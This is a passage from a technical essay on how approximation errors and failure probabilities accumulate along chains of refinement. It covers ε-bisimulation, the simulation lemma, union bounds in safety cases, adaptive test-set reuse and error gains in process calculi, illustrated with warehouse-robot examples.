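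$$|\Pr\nolimits_s(\text{goal}) - \Pr\nolimits_t(\text{goal})| \le \varepsilon \cdot \mathbb{E}_s[N],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_s[N]$ is the average of N for runs that start in s. The coupling explains this bound too. Each time step separates the runs with probability at most ε, and the i-th time step matters only if N is at least i. Adding ε × Pr(N ≥ i) over all i gives ε times the average of N. The loop rule for pGCL has the same form, with iterations in place of time steps.

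Version B can never reach the depot, so it has the special label. This excludes it, because ε-bisimilar states must have the same labels. Versions A and C are still ε-bisimilar, but they stay in the corridor for 1/ε time steps on average, so the bound on their difference is 1. The bound is informative only if runs usually end well before 1/ε time steps. A requirement that the robot never collide, however long it operates, can make N so large that the bound exceeds 1. The labelling takes little extra computation, since programs that compute the probability of reaching a goal typically first identify the states that can't reach it.

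Spork and colleagues show that real systems can reach this bound exactly. Suppose a robot leaves a corridor with probability 0.01 at each time step, and then finds the depot or a dead end with equal probability. In a modified version, the probability of finding the depot at each time step is 0.001 lower, and the probability of finding the dead end is 0.001 higher. Runs last 100 time steps on average, so the bound is 0.1, and the overall probability of reaching the depot falls by exactly that much, from 0.5 to 0.4.

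Another approach is to accept that two systems will eventually diverge. Bartoletti, Murgia and Zunino (2023), in *Sound Approximate and Asymptotic Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL*, require similarity only for a limited number of time steps. One of their examples compares an ideal padlock, which nobody can open without the combination, with a real one that a thief can open by guessing. The thief is sure to succeed with unlimited attempts, so the padlocks are similar only over a limited period. If the tolerance per step is ε and the period is k steps, the error in a property's probability thresholds grows at most in proportion to kε.

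This suits cryptography, where designers can use longer keys to make ε shrink much faster than k grows. Bartoletti and colleagues argue against using a discount factor here. Discounting reduces the weight of later time steps exponentially, so a system that an attacker could break after a fairly short time might count as almost perfectly secure.

### Why rewards add a second factor of the horizon

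A robot that earns a reward at every time step can lose much more value than a single event is worth. The standard bound on this loss is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It applies when an engineer estimates a policy's total reward by running the policy in a learned model of the environment. Suppose the model's distribution over next states is always within total variation distance ε of the real one, and each reward lies between 0 and 1.

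The model and the real environment start in the same state, so the first reward is the same in both. Each transition then adds at most ε to the distance between their state distributions. After t time steps the distance is at most tε, and so is the difference in the average reward at that point. Over a run with H rewards, the total difference is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(0 + 1 + \dots + (H-1)) = \frac{\varepsilon H(H-1)}{2} \le \frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2}.$$

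One factor of H comes from the number of rewards, and the other from the number of transitions before each reward, since the runs may have separated at any of them. A run ten times as long therefore has a bound about a hundred times as large. With ε = 0.001, the estimate can be wrong by at most 4.95 out of a possible 100 over 100 time steps, and by at most 499.5 out of a possible 1,000 over 1,000 time steps.

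If the only reward comes at the end of the run, the bound has a single factor of H. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers an agent that simulates H time steps and then evaluates the result. If the final reward is between 0 and 1, the agent's estimate is wrong by at most Hε (or 1, if that is smaller) plus the error of the evaluation. It also considers predicting the final reward directly, without a simulation. The error of a direct prediction does not accumulate over simulated time steps, but it may be larger to begin with.

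The total error from the reward function also grows at most linearly with H. If each predicted reward is off by up to 0.001, the total over 1,000 time steps is off by at most 1. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same comparison, and gives the quadratic growth of transition errors as the reason some methods simulate fewer than about 10 time steps at a time.

With a discount factor γ, the reward at time step t has weight γᵗ. The same calculation gives

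$$\varepsilon \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} t\,\gamma^t = \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of the horizon, and it again appears twice.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this bound is far too high for long horizons. It adds ε at every time step without limit, although two distributions can never be more than 1 apart. Lobel and Parr instead calculate how much the two state distributions overlap. After t time steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ, the same expression as in the coupling. If the model's rewards are exact, the difference in total discounted reward is then at most

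$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

The table compares the two bounds for ε = 0.001.

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible total | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99,990 | 9,091 |

In the last row, the original bound is about ten times the largest possible reward. The new bound is exact for a simple pair of environments. In the real environment, the robot stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every time step, while in the model it moves with probability ε at each step to a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. This error has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − ε). For small errors the two bounds nearly agree, and Lobel and Parr show that the original is the best possible linear approximation.

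The overlap argument also improves the bound for a fixed horizon. For 1,000 time steps and ε = 0.001, it lowers the largest possible difference from 499.5 to about 368.

These bounds compare the same policy in two environments. An engineer who uses the model to choose a policy can lose up to twice the bound, because the estimate may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one.

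### Many links and many time steps

For a chain of n links that all use ε-bisimulation, the tolerances per time step add. If each link has tolerance ε, the two ends of the chain are nε-bisimilar. Over k time steps, the probability of an event can therefore differ by at most

$$1-(1-n\varepsilon)^k,$$

provided that nε is at most 1. The table gives this bound for ε = 0.001, with the simpler estimate nkε in the last column.

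| Time steps | One link | Five links | nkε for five links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.394 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0.993 | 5 |

When nkε is small, doubling the number of links has about the same effect as doubling the length of the run. With five links and 1,000 time steps, almost no guarantee remains. Keeping the total difference below 0.01 over a run of that length would require a tolerance of about 0.000002 per link.

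Adding the tolerances first and then extending the sum over 100 time steps gives a bound of 0.394, while extending each link's tolerance over 100 steps first and then adding gives 5 × 0.095, or about 0.48. Both bounds are valid, but the first is tighter.

The differences of 0.63 and 0.99 at 1,000 time steps are worst cases. A chain reaches them if every link adds the same kind of error, the error can occur at every time step, and the robot never recovers from it. For example, if the original robot never gets stuck and each of five updates raises the probability of getting stuck by 0.001 per time step, the final robot has a 0.993 probability of being stuck after 1,000 time steps.

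Most systems have smaller differences. For example, if an update changes the robot's behaviour at only one junction, and the robot crosses that junction at most 10 times in a run, the update changes the probability of any event by at most about 0.01, however long the run is.

Rewards follow the same pattern. If each of the five links changes the transition probabilities by up to 0.001, the total reward over 1,000 time steps can change by up to about 801 out of 1,000, compared with 368 for one link.

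### When the difference stops growing

In some systems, the effects of an error fade. Suppose an aisle in the warehouse is either clear or blocked. At each time step, a clear aisle becomes blocked with probability 0.1, and a blocked aisle clears with probability 0.4. If the aisle is blocked with probability p now, it will be blocked with probability 0.1 + 0.5p one step later. Any difference in p therefore halves at each step, and after 20 steps less than a millionth of it remains. Systems that approach the same long-run distribution from every starting point are called mixing.

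A short derivation shows what this does to an approximation. Suppose each time step multiplies the distance between any two state distributions by at most ρ, where ρ is less than 1, and the approximate system adds a new error of at most ε. If $d_t$ is the distance between the exact and approximate distributions after t time steps, then

$$d_{t+1} \le \rho\, d_t + \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_t \le \varepsilon\,(1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \cdots) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\rho}.$$

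This limit does not depend on t. For the aisle, ρ is 0.5, so an error of 0.001 per time step never produces a distance above 0.002. For example, if the probability that a clear aisle becomes blocked is 0.101 instead of 0.1, the long-run probability that it is blocked rises from 0.2 to about 0.2016.

Mixing also makes the bound on the total difference in reward grow with H instead of H². Over H time steps, the difference is at most εH/(1 − ρ), which for the aisle is 2 out of 1,000 instead of 368. But the bound is useful only if the system mixes quickly enough that 1 − ρ is larger than ε. With ρ = 0.9999 and ε = 0.001, the bound on the distance at each step, ε/(1 − ρ), is 10, but that distance can never exceed 1 anyway.

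The probabilities of events that depend on the whole run can still differ greatly. An observer who counts how often a clear aisle becomes blocked over a million time steps can usually tell whether the probability is 0.1 or 0.101, even though seeing the aisle's state at any one time is almost no help. Permanent failures can prevent mixing altogether. If a stuck robot never moves again and a patrolling robot cannot fail, the two do not approach the same distribution.

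A difference can also shrink because both runs reach their end. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, study systems that spend a random, exponentially distributed time in each state before moving on. They allow an additive tolerance ε on the transition probabilities and a factor c on the rates at which the system leaves its states. If q is the highest rate, the probability of reaching a goal by time T differs by at most

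$$1-e^{-qT(c(1+\varepsilon)-1)}.$$

This general bound rises towards 1 as T grows. Spork and colleagues also prove bounds that eventually fall back towards 0, but these require the two systems to have identical transition probabilities and differ only in speed. Within each system, all states must have the same rate, and every run must end, with probability 1, in either the goal or a permanent failure state. If the rates within a system vary, transforming the system first can sometimes make them equal without reducing the difference being bounded.

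Under these conditions, both systems take the same routes with the same probabilities, but one arrives earlier. Suppose a robot reaches the depot in a single move that takes an hour on average, and a new version moves at a rate 10% higher. The difference between their probabilities of having arrived peaks at about 0.035, shortly before the one-hour mark. After ten hours the difference is about 0.00003, while the general bound is 0.67.

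How quickly the improved bound falls depends on how soon runs end. Spork and colleagues measure this with the eigenvalue of the transition probability matrix that has the second-largest absolute value. The closer this absolute value is to 1, the more slowly the bound falls. In one example, a queue has room for four tasks and fails when a fifth arrives. The eigenvalue is 0.73 when tasks arrive three times as fast as the server completes them, and 0.98 when the server completes tasks twice as fast as they arrive, because the queue then takes much longer to fail. For early deadlines, the bound is much larger than the actual difference, so Spork and colleagues take the smaller of this bound and another that is tighter there.

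These results do not assume ergodicity, which means that a Markov chain settles into the same long-run behaviour from any start. Spork and colleagues note that earlier work on small changes to Markov chains often makes this assumption, and usually bounds the error in the long-run distribution. Their systems can end in success or failure, with probabilities that depend on the starting state. If the two versions differ in their transition probabilities as well as their speeds, they may end in different states, and a longer run will not remove the difference.

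## Links that hold only with some probability

The bounds so far assume that every link always stays within its tolerance. A learned reward model usually comes with a weaker guarantee, such as "with probability 99%, the model's scores are within 0.002 of the reward function". Here the failure probability δ is 0.01, and if the 0.002 bound fails, the scores could be wrong by any amount.

### Runs, samples and beliefs

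A failure probability can refer to runs of the system, to the draw of the data, or to a person's belief in an argument. Suppose a company trains 100 robots, each on its own random sample of human judgments, and operates each for 1,000 shifts. If every robot collides in 1% of its shifts, each has about 10 collisions. If instead 1% of samples are bad, and a robot trained on a bad sample collides in every shift, about one robot has 1,000 collisions and the rest have none. Both fleets have about 1,000 collisions in total, but finding and replacing one robot would help only in the second.

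The 1% could also be an engineer's doubt about a proof that the robots' software is safe. If the proof is wrong, all 100 robots may be unsafe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this doubt to doubt about a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sun have been wrong one time in 20, people can be 95% confident in the next one. The 95% describes the forecasting process, so it is separate from any probability the forecast itself gives.

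The three figures of 1% each refer to a different set of possibilities, so their sum, 3%, is not the probability of any event. One can only nest them, by saying that the engineer is 99% confident that at least 99% of samples produce a robot that collides in at most 1% of its shifts.

Before adding such figures, we have to convert them into probabilities of the same kind. An engineer who knows only that 1% of samples are bad can reasonably have a 1% doubt about the sample in use. Adding the 1% doubt about the proof gives a doubt of at most 2% about the statement "this robot collides in at most 1% of its shifts". The conversion stops working once the engineer has other evidence about the sample. Edgington (1995) points out in *The Logic of Uncertainty* that after a coin has landed, we may have evidence of how it fell, and then we need not rely on the chance it had before the toss. Likewise,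 an engineer who sees the reward model give high scores to obvious collisions should have much more than a 1% doubt about the sample.

Designers can choose how much uncertainty to include in a claim. Barrett and colleagues study safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. A developer could claim that a system poses no cyber risk, or only that the probability of harm above a certain size is below some figure. The second claim is weaker, so it is easier to be confident in. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) suggest that a safety case could account for randomness in the world within the claim and assess uncertainty about the evidence separately.

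### Why failure probabilities add

Let $F_i$ be the event that link i fails, and let its probability be at most $\delta_i$. For two links,

$$\Pr(F_1 \text{ or } F_2) = \Pr(F_1) + \Pr(F_2) - \Pr(F_1 \text{ and } F_2) \le \delta_1 + \delta_2.$$

Adding one link at a time extends this to a chain of n links:

$$\Pr(\text{some link fails}) \le \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \cdots + \delta_n.$$

This is the union bound, or Boole's inequality, and it holds however the failures are related. Edgington illustrates it with two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, laid lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1, where they must overlap by at least 0.7. If the lengths are the probabilities that two statements are true, the overlap is the probability that both are true. The pGCL rule that a program achieves two goals together with probability at least p + q − 1 is the same inequality applied to runs of a program.

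The philosopher Ernest Adams applied the bound to logic. Adams and Levine define a proposition's uncertainty as the probability that it is false. Their theorem states that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. This follows because a valid argument can have a false conclusion only if at least one premise is false, and the union bound limits the probability of that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the original result to Patrick Suppes in 1966. It adds that if the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them, some assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to the sum.

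A refinement chain is an argument of this kind. Its premises are that each link holds, and its conclusion is that the last object satisfies the guarantee of the first. The links' failure probabilities are useful only if this argument is valid, meaning that the links, when they all hold, combine into a guarantee for the whole chain. Edgington gives two examples that show why validity matters. Someone who is 90% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John, and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue, must be at least 70% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue, because having a higher mark is transitive. Winning at tennis is not transitive, so 90% confidence that Mary will beat John and 80% confidence that John will beat Sue imply nothing about whether Mary will beat Sue.

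Small uncertainties can add up to certain failure. In the lottery paradox, each of a million premises has the form "ticket number n won't win". Every premise is almost certain, but the conclusion that no ticket will win is false.

The sum can also be too pessimistic when an argument contains spare premises. Suppose a conclusion requires p and at least one of q and r, and the uncertainties are 1/11 for p and 2/11 each for q and r. The plain sum is 5/11. Adams and Levine proved a refined version that weights each premise's uncertainty by 1/m, where m is the size of the smallest set of premises that includes it and whose removal makes the argument fail. Here p has weight 1, and q and r each have weight ½ because the argument fails only if both are removed. This lowers the bound to 3/11.

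### Five links at 99%

Suppose each of five links holds with probability 99%. The probability that all five hold depends on how their failures are related.

| Relation between the failures | Probability that all five links hold |
|---|---|
| No two links ever fail together | 95% |
| Failures are independent | 0.99⁵, or about 95.1% |
| Links share an assumption that is wrong with probability 0.6% | about 97.4% |
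| All five always fail together | 99% |

The union bound guarantees 95% in every case. Proving that the failures are independent would raise this by only a tenth of a percentage point, so it is rarely worth the effort when the failure probabilities are small. Barrett and colleagues find the same for part of a safety case with seven components, where 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each component, whether they add the doubts or multiply the confidences. They describe the sum as exact for independent doubts, but it is exact only if no two doubts can be correct together. They expect 99.3% to be extremely hard to reach, and a full safety case has many more components.

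The difference between the union bound and the product matters when confidence is low. One claim in their study is that a developer would take an AI system offline within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. To do so, the developer must detect the attack, then update the safety case, then shut the system down. Bloomfield and Rushby reconsider the example with confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% in these steps. The doubts add up to more than 100%, so the union bound gives no guarantee, while the product is about 21.8%. They argue that the product is exact here, even though the steps are not independent, because each figure already assumes that the previous steps succeeded. Likewise, if each of the five links in a refinement chain holds with probability 99% given that all earlier links held, the whole chain holds with probability 95.1%.

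In the third row of the table, all five links rely on the same floor plan of the warehouse. The plan is wrong with probability 0.6%, in which case every link fails. Each link also has its own independent faults, which bring its total failure probability to 1%. Because the links share the plan, their failures are correlated, so if one link has failed, the others are more likely to have failed too. The sum of the links' failure probabilities is still a valid upper bound on the chain's failure probability, but it counts a wrong floor plan five times, although the chain fails only once.

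Correlated faults do harm when safety depends on a backup. In an example with invented numbers, Bloomfield and Rushby consider software and a test oracle, the reference that decides whether a test result is right. Developers derive both from a specification that is correct with probability 99%. The software is right with probability 99% and the oracle with probability 95% if the specification is correct, but these probabilities fall to 50% and 2% if it is wrong. The probability that both are faulty is then about 0.54%, six times what it would be if their faults were independent. The probability that at least one is faulty is 6.9%, slightly lower than the 7.3% for independent faults. A shared assumption therefore makes it a little more likely that a chain holds throughout, but much more likely that the software and its oracle are faulty together.

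The same caution applies when two methods support one link. If testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and analysing the code without running it gives 90%, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts of 5% and 10% to get 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. This assumes the doubts are independent. Without that assumption, the combined confidence could be as low as 95%.

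### Combining tolerances and failure probabilities

Suppose link i stays within tolerance $\varepsilon_i$ with probability at least $1-\delta_i$, and the tolerances add whenever all the links hold. Then

$$\Pr\Big(\text{total deviation} \le \sum_i \varepsilon_i\Big) \ge 1 - \sum_i \delta_i.$$

The probability that at least one link fails is at most the sum of the links' failure probabilities (the union bound). If every link holds, the tolerances add as before. For example, if five links each have a tolerance of 0.002 and a failure probability of 0.01, the total deviation is at most 0.01 with probability at least 95%. If the tolerances combine differently, the appropriate total replaces $\sum \varepsilon_i$, but the failure probabilities still add.

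*A program logic for union bounds* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2016) turns this kind of bookkeeping into a program logic called aHL. An aHL statement consists of a program, a condition on its starting state, a condition on its final state, and an upper bound on the probability that the final condition is false. The conditions are ordinary true-or-false statements, so a proof can handle probabilities separately. The probability bounds add when programs run in sequence and, as *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability* (2018) explains, when a proof combines two final conditions for the same program.

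A designer can often accept a larger tolerance in return for a smaller failure probability. *An Assertion-Based Program Logic for Probabilistic Programs* (2018) gives an aHL rule for Laplace noise, a symmetric random error whose larger values become exponentially rarer. If the noise has scale b, its size is at most

$$b \ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

except with probability δ. Suppose a robot adds five measured distances, each with noise of scale 1 cm. For δ = 0.01, each error is at most 4.6 cm, so the total is within 23 cm with probability at least 95%. For δ = 0.001, the total is within 34.5 cm with probability at least 99.5%. The designer gets a failure probability ten times smaller for a tolerance only 1.5 times larger.

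### From failure probability to expected loss

Write E for the total tolerance and D for the total failure probability. If the loss is at most E when all links hold, and never more than M, the average loss is at most

$$(1-D)\,E + D\,M.$$

With E = 0.01, D = 0.05 and M = 1, the bound is 0.0595, and most of it comes from the failures, even though they are rare. Halving every tolerance therefore lowers the bound only to about 0.055, while halving every failure probability lowers it to about 0.035.

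Without a maximum loss, E and D do not bound the average loss. For the same E and D, a failure with probability 5% adds £50,000 to the average if the damage is £1 million, and £50 million if the damage is £1 billion. The average can be infinite even when every possible loss is finite. Suppose the probability of failure is still 5%, and half of all failures cost £2, a quarter cost £4, an eighth cost £8, and so on without end. Each of the infinitely many possible costs then adds 5p to the average.

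Safety engineers therefore have to show separately that the damage would be limited. For each doubt that remains in a safety case, Bloomfield and Rushby combine the likelihood of having misjudged it with its worst possible consequences. Barrett and colleagues note that this is difficult for new kinds of cyberattack, because nobody can list the harms in advance. They suggest relying more on resilience, which limits the damage whatever its cause.

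### Averaging over branches

If a program's failure probability depends on which branch it takes, a proof in aHL has to use the worst branch's probability. A proof in Eris, the logic in *Error Credits*, can use the average over the branches by dividing its permitted error, counted in credits, among them.

In one example, a program picks a whole number from 0 to 3 at random. It returns the right answer for 0 and 1. For 2 and 3 it flips a coin, and one side of the coin leads to a wrong answer for 2, and likewise for 3. The four branches need 0, 0, ½ and ½ credits, so the program needs

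$$\tfrac14\left(0 + 0 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\right) = \tfrac14.$$

This is exactly the probability of a wrong answer, while the worst branch would give ½. For 3, the other side of the coin leads to an endless loop, which this version of Eris does not count as an error. A stricter version does count it, so the program needs ⅜ there.

The same rule helps with repeated calls. If a program calls a function a random number of times, uniformly distributed from 0 to K, and each call needs ε credits, the program needs εK/2 credits in total instead of εK. A proof can also save credits for later. For example, some data structures occasionally copy all their contents, which creates many chances of error at once. The proof can set aside the same small number of credits at every insertion and use the saved credits when the copying happens.

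Bloomfield and Rushby average confidence in a similar way when a safety case treats each hazard separately. If three hazards account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence in the three arguments is 90%, 95% and 80%, the weighted average is 90.5%. This is the right figure if only one hazard will occur. If the robot will face all three, every argument has to be correct, and the union bound gives a lower limit of only 65% for confidence that they all are.

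### Why a reused check loses its failure probability

Engineers often check a link on a test set, a random sample of cases that they did not use for training. The usual guarantee is that, for any fixed model, the check gives a misleading result on at most a fraction δ of possible test sets. This guarantee no longer applies if the engineers chose the model after seeing results from the same test set, because the model then depends on the sample. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of machine-learning competitions, where entrants test many models on the same hidden data and adjust them after each score.

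If engineers fix five models in advance and check them all on one test set with δ = 0.01, the union bound limits the total failure probability to 5%, even if the failures are correlated. The bound rises if the design of each model depends on all the earlier results. If each check gives a pass or a fail, the first model has one possible version, the second has two, the third has four, the fourth has eight and the fifth has sixteen. The engineers use the test results to choose among these versions, and the test set could misjudge any version they choose, so the bound has to cover all 31 and rises to 31%. If the engineers instead abandon the project as soon as a check fails, each model has only one possible version, and the bound is 5% again.

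Dwork and colleagues prove the general rule behind this count. If earlier results could have taken N different values, the next check fails with probability at most Nδ. For results that fit into k bits, the bound is $2^k\delta$. A pass-or-fail result is one bit, but a score with three decimal places has about a thousand possible values. After one such score, the bound for a check with δ = 0.01 is about 10, which guarantees nothing. Training a policy against a reward model is a more extreme case, because training searches for behaviour that the model scores too highly.

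A larger test set can make up for a limited amount of reuse. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, about 1,060 cases are enough to estimate an average score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05, with a 1% chance of failure. If the engineers had already seen ten pass-or-fail results from the same test set, they would need about 2,450 cases for the same guarantee.

Another remedy is to add random noise to the results. Differential privacy requires that changing any one case in the data barely changes the probabilities of the possible outputs. Dwork and colleagues show that if earlier results came from a sufficiently private procedure, a later check that would mislead with probability δ on fresh data misleads with probability at most $3\sqrt{\delta}$. For example, a probability of one in a million rises to at most three in a thousand.

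Thresholdout is a method for checking models against a test set while revealing little about it. If a model's test score is close to its training score, the engineer learns only that the two agree. Otherwise, the engineer receives the test score with noise added. The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer reliably grows exponentially with the size of the test set, provided that the engineer's models do not overfit too often.

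## When errors are amplified or damped along the chain

A chain's final error can be much larger than the sum of its tolerances, because a link may enlarge the error it receives. The factor by which a link multiplies that error is called its gain. For example, the link that squared an approximate square root had a gain of about 200. Other links have a gain below 1, so they shrink the errors that reach them.

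Suppose engineers intend link j to perform a translation $T_j$, but carry out a slightly different one. The tolerance $\varepsilon_j$ is the largest distance between the two results for any input. The gain $L_j$ limits how far $T_j$ spreads its inputs: if two inputs are a distance x apart, their translations are at most $L_j x$ apart. Let $e_{j-1}$ be the error that reaches link j. Applying the intended translation to the faulty input gives a result within $L_j e_{j-1}$ of the correct one, and what the engineers produce is within $\varepsilon_j$ of that result. By the triangle inequality,

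$$e_j \le L_j\, e_{j-1} + \varepsilon_j.$$

For three links, applying this repeatedly from $e_0 = 0$ gives $e_3 \le L_3L_2\,\varepsilon_1 + L_3\,\varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_3$. For n links,

$$e_n \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{n} L_j.$$

Each tolerance is multiplied by the gains of all later links. The table shows how much each of five links contributes to the final bound if every tolerance is 0.01.

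| Gain of every link | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Link 4 | Link 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.0006 | 0.0013 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

With a gain of 2, the first link accounts for more than half of the total, since each of the four later links doubles its error. Halving the first link's tolerance lowers the bound from 0.31 to 0.23, while halving the last link's lowers it only to 0.305. With a gain of ½, the last link matters most. In the chain from values to a policy, the first link is the translation into a formal specification. Nobody knows how to measure the error in that translation, and it is also the error that matters most if the later gains exceed one.

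The gap between damped and amplified errors widens as the chain gets longer. With a gain of ½, the total error stays below 0.02 however many links there are, while with a gain of 2 it reaches 10.23 after ten links.

The order of the gains matters too. For three links with tolerances of 0.01 each, where the second has a gain of 10 and the third a gain of 1/10, the bound is 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.021. Swapping the two gains raises it to 0.01 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.12, because the second link's own error is now multiplied by 10 instead of 1/10.

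### Operators that pass errors on unchanged

Gebler, Larsen and Tini (2016), in *Compositional bisimulation metric reasoning with Probabilistic Process Calculi*, worked out how much the common ways of combining systems can enlarge a difference. A process calculus is a small language for building large systems from smaller ones with operators such as "first this, then that". They measured difference with the behavioural metric, extended to systems with open choices and discounted by a factor γ per step, where γ = 1 means no discount.

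An operator is non-expansive if the distance between two combined systems is at most the sum of the distances between their parts. Replacing one part then changes the whole by no more than the part changed, which is a gain of at most 1. Gebler and colleagues prove this for sequences, choices and several kinds of parallel operation. Without discounting, if the first parts of two sequences differ by a and the second parts by b, both below 1, the sequences differ by at most

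$$a + (1-a)\,b.$$

The factor 1 − a appears because the second parts can add a new difference only if the first parts behaved alike. Differences of 0.02 and 0.03 therefore give 0.0494 instead of 0.05. For a choice between two processes, the bound is the larger of the two differences. Adding a step before a process multiplies any difference by γ, which is below one with discounting, so the difference shrinks.

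### Repetition and copying

A system that uses the same part many times can have a much larger gain. Suppose a robot's delivery trip differs from the specified trip by d, and the robot makes n trips in a row. Let $D_n$ be the bound for n trips. Since n + 1 trips are one trip followed by n more, the rule for sequences gives

$$D_{n+1} = d + (\gamma - d)\,D_n.$$

This is the law for chains again, with a tolerance of d and a gain of γ − d. Its solution is

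$$D_n = d\,\frac{1-(\gamma-d)^n}{1-(\gamma-d)}.$$

Without discounting, this simplifies to $1-(1-d)^n$, the same expression as the bound for ε-bisimulation over n time steps. So n repetitions amplify d by at most a factor of n. Here too, a robot that can get stuck on every trip reaches the bound exactly.

If the trips never end, the bound approaches d/(1 − γ + d). Without discounting (γ = 1), this equals 1 for every d above 0, so the gain from unlimited repetition has no finite upper bound. With γ = 0.99, the gain is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100, and d = 0.001 gives a bound of about 0.09.

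Gebler and colleagues obtain similar results for systems that run several copies of a process at once. The table lists the gain of each operator.

| Operator | Gain without discounting | Gain with γ below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One extra step before a process | 1 | γ |
| Sequence, choice, parallel operation | 1 | at most 1 |
| n repetitions or n parallel copies | n | at most n |
| Parallel copies, stopping with probability p after each | 1/p | 1/(1 − (1−p)γ²) |
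| Unlimited repetition | no finite gain | 1/(1 − γ) |
| Unlimited parallel copies | no finite gain | 1/(1 − γ²) |
| Repeated forking | no finite gain | no finite gain, but continuous |

In the fourth row, 1/p is the average number of copies. A system that makes ten copies on average therefore multiplies a small difference by at most about ten, even though the number of copies has no upper limit.

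The last row concerns an operator modelled on the operating-system fork command. When the original process can go left or right, the forked version does both in parallel. Suppose a process makes ten such choices, and each of its 1,024 possible endings fails with probability 0.001. An observer of the original process sees one ending, so its distance from a process that never fails is 0.001. The forked version reaches all 1,024 endings, and at least one of them fails with probability 0.64. The error can grow by a larger factor when a process makes more choices, so no single gain holds for every process.

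With discounting, forking is still continuous, meaning that one can keep the final difference as small as one likes by making the initial difference d small enough. Within k steps, forking multiplies d by at most $2^k$, and all later differences together add at most $\gamma^k$. The final difference is therefore at most $2^k d + \gamma^k$ for any k. With γ = 0.9, using this bound to guarantee a final difference below 0.1 requires d to be below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹.

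Copying also lets a surrounding program detect tiny differences statistically. Suppose one component returns "true" with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.51. A program that runs the component 100,000 times and checks whether more than 50.5% of the results are "true" answers yes about 0.1% of the time for the first and 99.9% for the second. *Metric Reasoning about λ-Terms* (2015) gives this argument for functional programs that terminate with probability 1, and restricts copying for that reason. Its 2017 sequel, which has the same main title, finds that copying alone does not always have this effect. But if surrounding programs can amplify every difference, any two components that they can copy are at distance either 0 or 1, so a tolerance between 0 and 1 is impossible.

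### Feedback and gains below one

A gain below one usually comes from a comparison with the original. In the earlier example, each of the developer's updates lowers the warehouse robot's probability of stopping for a person by 0.01. Suppose the developer now compares the robot with the original specification before each update and removes half of the gap. A gap of e then becomes at most ½e + 0.01 after the update, and it never exceeds 0.02. If the comparison is wrong by up to 0.004, halving the measured gap adds an error of up to 0.002 each time, and the limit rises to 0.024.

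Feedback reduces only deviations from its reference. For example, the standard method for computing values in a Markov decision process repeatedly sets the value of each action to its reward plus γ times the best value available in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, uses the fact that each round multiplies the difference between two tables of values by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 10 shrinks to less than 0.1 after 44 rounds.

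An error in the reward function does not fade, because the method uses the reward again in every round. If two reward functions differ by at most ε, their optimal values differ by some amount D that satisfies D ≤ ε + γD, so

$$D \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99, the link from rewards to optimal values has a gain of 100. The repeated rounds correct the table towards the given reward function, even if that function misrepresents what people wanted.

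### Changing the measure of distance

The law for chains requires each link's output to be measured with the same distance as the next link's input. If one link has a bound in metres and the next needs a bound in probability, converting the first bound acts like an additional link.

One common conversion starts from relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions p and q it is

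$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Machine-learning engineers often use it to limit how far training may move a policy from an earlier one. Pinsker's inequality converts it into total variation distance:

$$d_{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 D(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

A relative entropy of 0.0002 guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.01. This bound is proportional to the square root of the relative entropy, so an engineer who wants to guarantee a distance ten times smaller needs a relative entropy a hundred times smaller. The square root is unavoidable for small values, as *On f-Divergences* (2018) explains. The bound is almost exact for a fair coin and one that lands heads 51% of the time.

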